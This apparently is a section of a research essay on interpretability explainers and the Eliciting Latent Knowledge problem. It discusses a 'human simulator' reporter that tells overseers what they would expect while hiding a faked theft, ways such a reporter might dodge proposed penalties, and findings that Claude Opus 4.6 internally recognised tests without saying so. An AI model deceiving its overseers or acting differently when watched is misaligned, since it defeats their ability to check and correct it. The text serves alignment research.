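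Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by having a judge model reward claims it could verify and penalise those it could show to be false. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague, so they limited it to the last 50 steps. The judge compares claims with the text and with likely continuations, and a claim about the target's inner state that it can't check is neither rewarded nor penalised. The reward therefore mainly improves the claims that a person could check without an explainer.

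### Two reporters that give the same answers

Training on answers that people can check has a deeper problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates with an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

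The resulting reporter could be either a direct translator, which uses the predictor's state to work out where the diamond is, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | no | yes |

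Only the first two situations can occur in the training data, because in the third nobody knows the right answer. If people never make mistakes, both reporters fit the data perfectly and the likelihood ratio is 1. Any mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

A simplicity prior may favour the translator when the predictor is small and the simulator when it is large. The translator seems simpler because it only has to specify how the predictor represents things like diamonds, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the translator may get longer as the predictor grows, whereas the simulator's length depends only on the human model. If the simulator takes 10,000 bits and a small predictor needs a translator of 8,000 bits, the prior favours the translator by 2²⁰⁰⁰ to 1. If a predictor that models individual atoms needs a translator of 15,000 bits,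 the prior favours the simulator by 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ to 1. The choice of programming language affects the point at which this reversal happens, but not whether it happens.

Christiano and colleagues considered several other penalties and found a possible way around each.

- Penalising computation could help the translator, which can reuse the predictor's work. But imitating a person may still be cheaper if the training questions are easy for people. They regard this approach as more hopeful than penalising complexity.
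- Penalising reporters that wait for the predictor's final result could exclude one that needs the finished video. But the predictor may work out that nobody will notice a theft before it works out whether the theft will happen.
- Checking that answers to different questions fit together could expose a simulator, unless it learns to keep its story consistent.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among stories that fit the video. This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

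The explainers described above face milder versions of the problem. LatentQA's answers come from a model that wrote the prompt, so an explainer can do well by recovering the prompt and reporting what a reader would conclude. Bauer and colleagues made this harder by splitting the target's written reasoning in two, giving the explainer activations from only the first part, and asking about the second. The correct answer then depends on what the target went on to write, not on what someone reading the first part would guess. Splitting the reasoning this way raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

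Natural language autoencoders don't need labelled answers, but their training can also fail to distinguish an explanation that describes the target model's reasoning from one that repeats its input, since both can help the reconstructor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training scores an explanation against a single activation and doesn't require it to rule out a rival account.

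Bazzani and Mossing measured how much an autoencoder's explanations copy the input text. Their autoencoder reads activations from 12 consecutive positions, and its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard design. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no explanation, accounted for 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full autoencoder. They also found that reconstruction, the standard measure of success, can be misleading. It continued to improve with longer training, even though the explanations became less informative about how the target model solved mathematics problems.

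### Predictions and interventions

A practical reply is that an explainer only needs to support correct predictions and successful interventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The explanation of the activation at the end of that line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to make it about "mouse", then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They added the difference between the vectors to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

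This distinguishes the normal verbalizer from one that swaps "rabbit" and "mouse". If the verbalizer had swapped the two words, the same edit would have pushed the target model towards "rabbit". The test works because the target model's output is in English, so people can read it without another explainer.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and changing the activation randomly had less effect. The edit may have made the model treat the formula as a penalty for even numbers, or it may have only reduced the formula's influence. If the user asked for any number at all,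 the model should give odd answers under the first explanation but show no particular preference under the second.

Interventions are still unreliable. The rhyme experiment succeeded only about half the time, and replacing the activation outright with its reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly suggests that closely reproducing a model's activations may not be enough to reproduce its behaviour.

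The evidence on prediction is weaker. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), AI agents read a transcript and estimated whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the target's behaviour. According to Bazzani and Mossing, agents that could also consult an explainer did no better than those that had only the transcript.

Their own test used a series of multiple-choice questions in which a mark indicated the right answer on every question but the last, where it indicated a wrong one. The explanations had to show whether the mark had caused the target model's mistake. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 steps of training, and none of their new designs raised it. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

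Explainers have been more useful for suggesting hypotheses that people can check in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. These examples supported the hypothesis independently of the explainer's prior.

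A model's beliefs are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used explanations of Opus 4.6's activations to detect whether it recognised that it was being tested. Signs of this appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The signs became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But more realistic prompts also look less like tests, so the result would be the same if the activations represented only a resemblance to tests. To tell belief from resemblance, researchers would need to find cases where the model's behaviour changes because it believes it is being tested, and not just because the prompt resembles a test.

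Some pairs of descriptions can't be separated in this way. If a rational and a perverse description of the target, like those of the tea drinker, lead to equally good reconstructions and the same results after every intervention, the explainer's prior determines which one it writes. It will almost certainly write the rational one, because people usually describe one another that way. This habit, like Lewis's principle of charity, suits people, but the explainer was meant partly to test whether it also suits the target.
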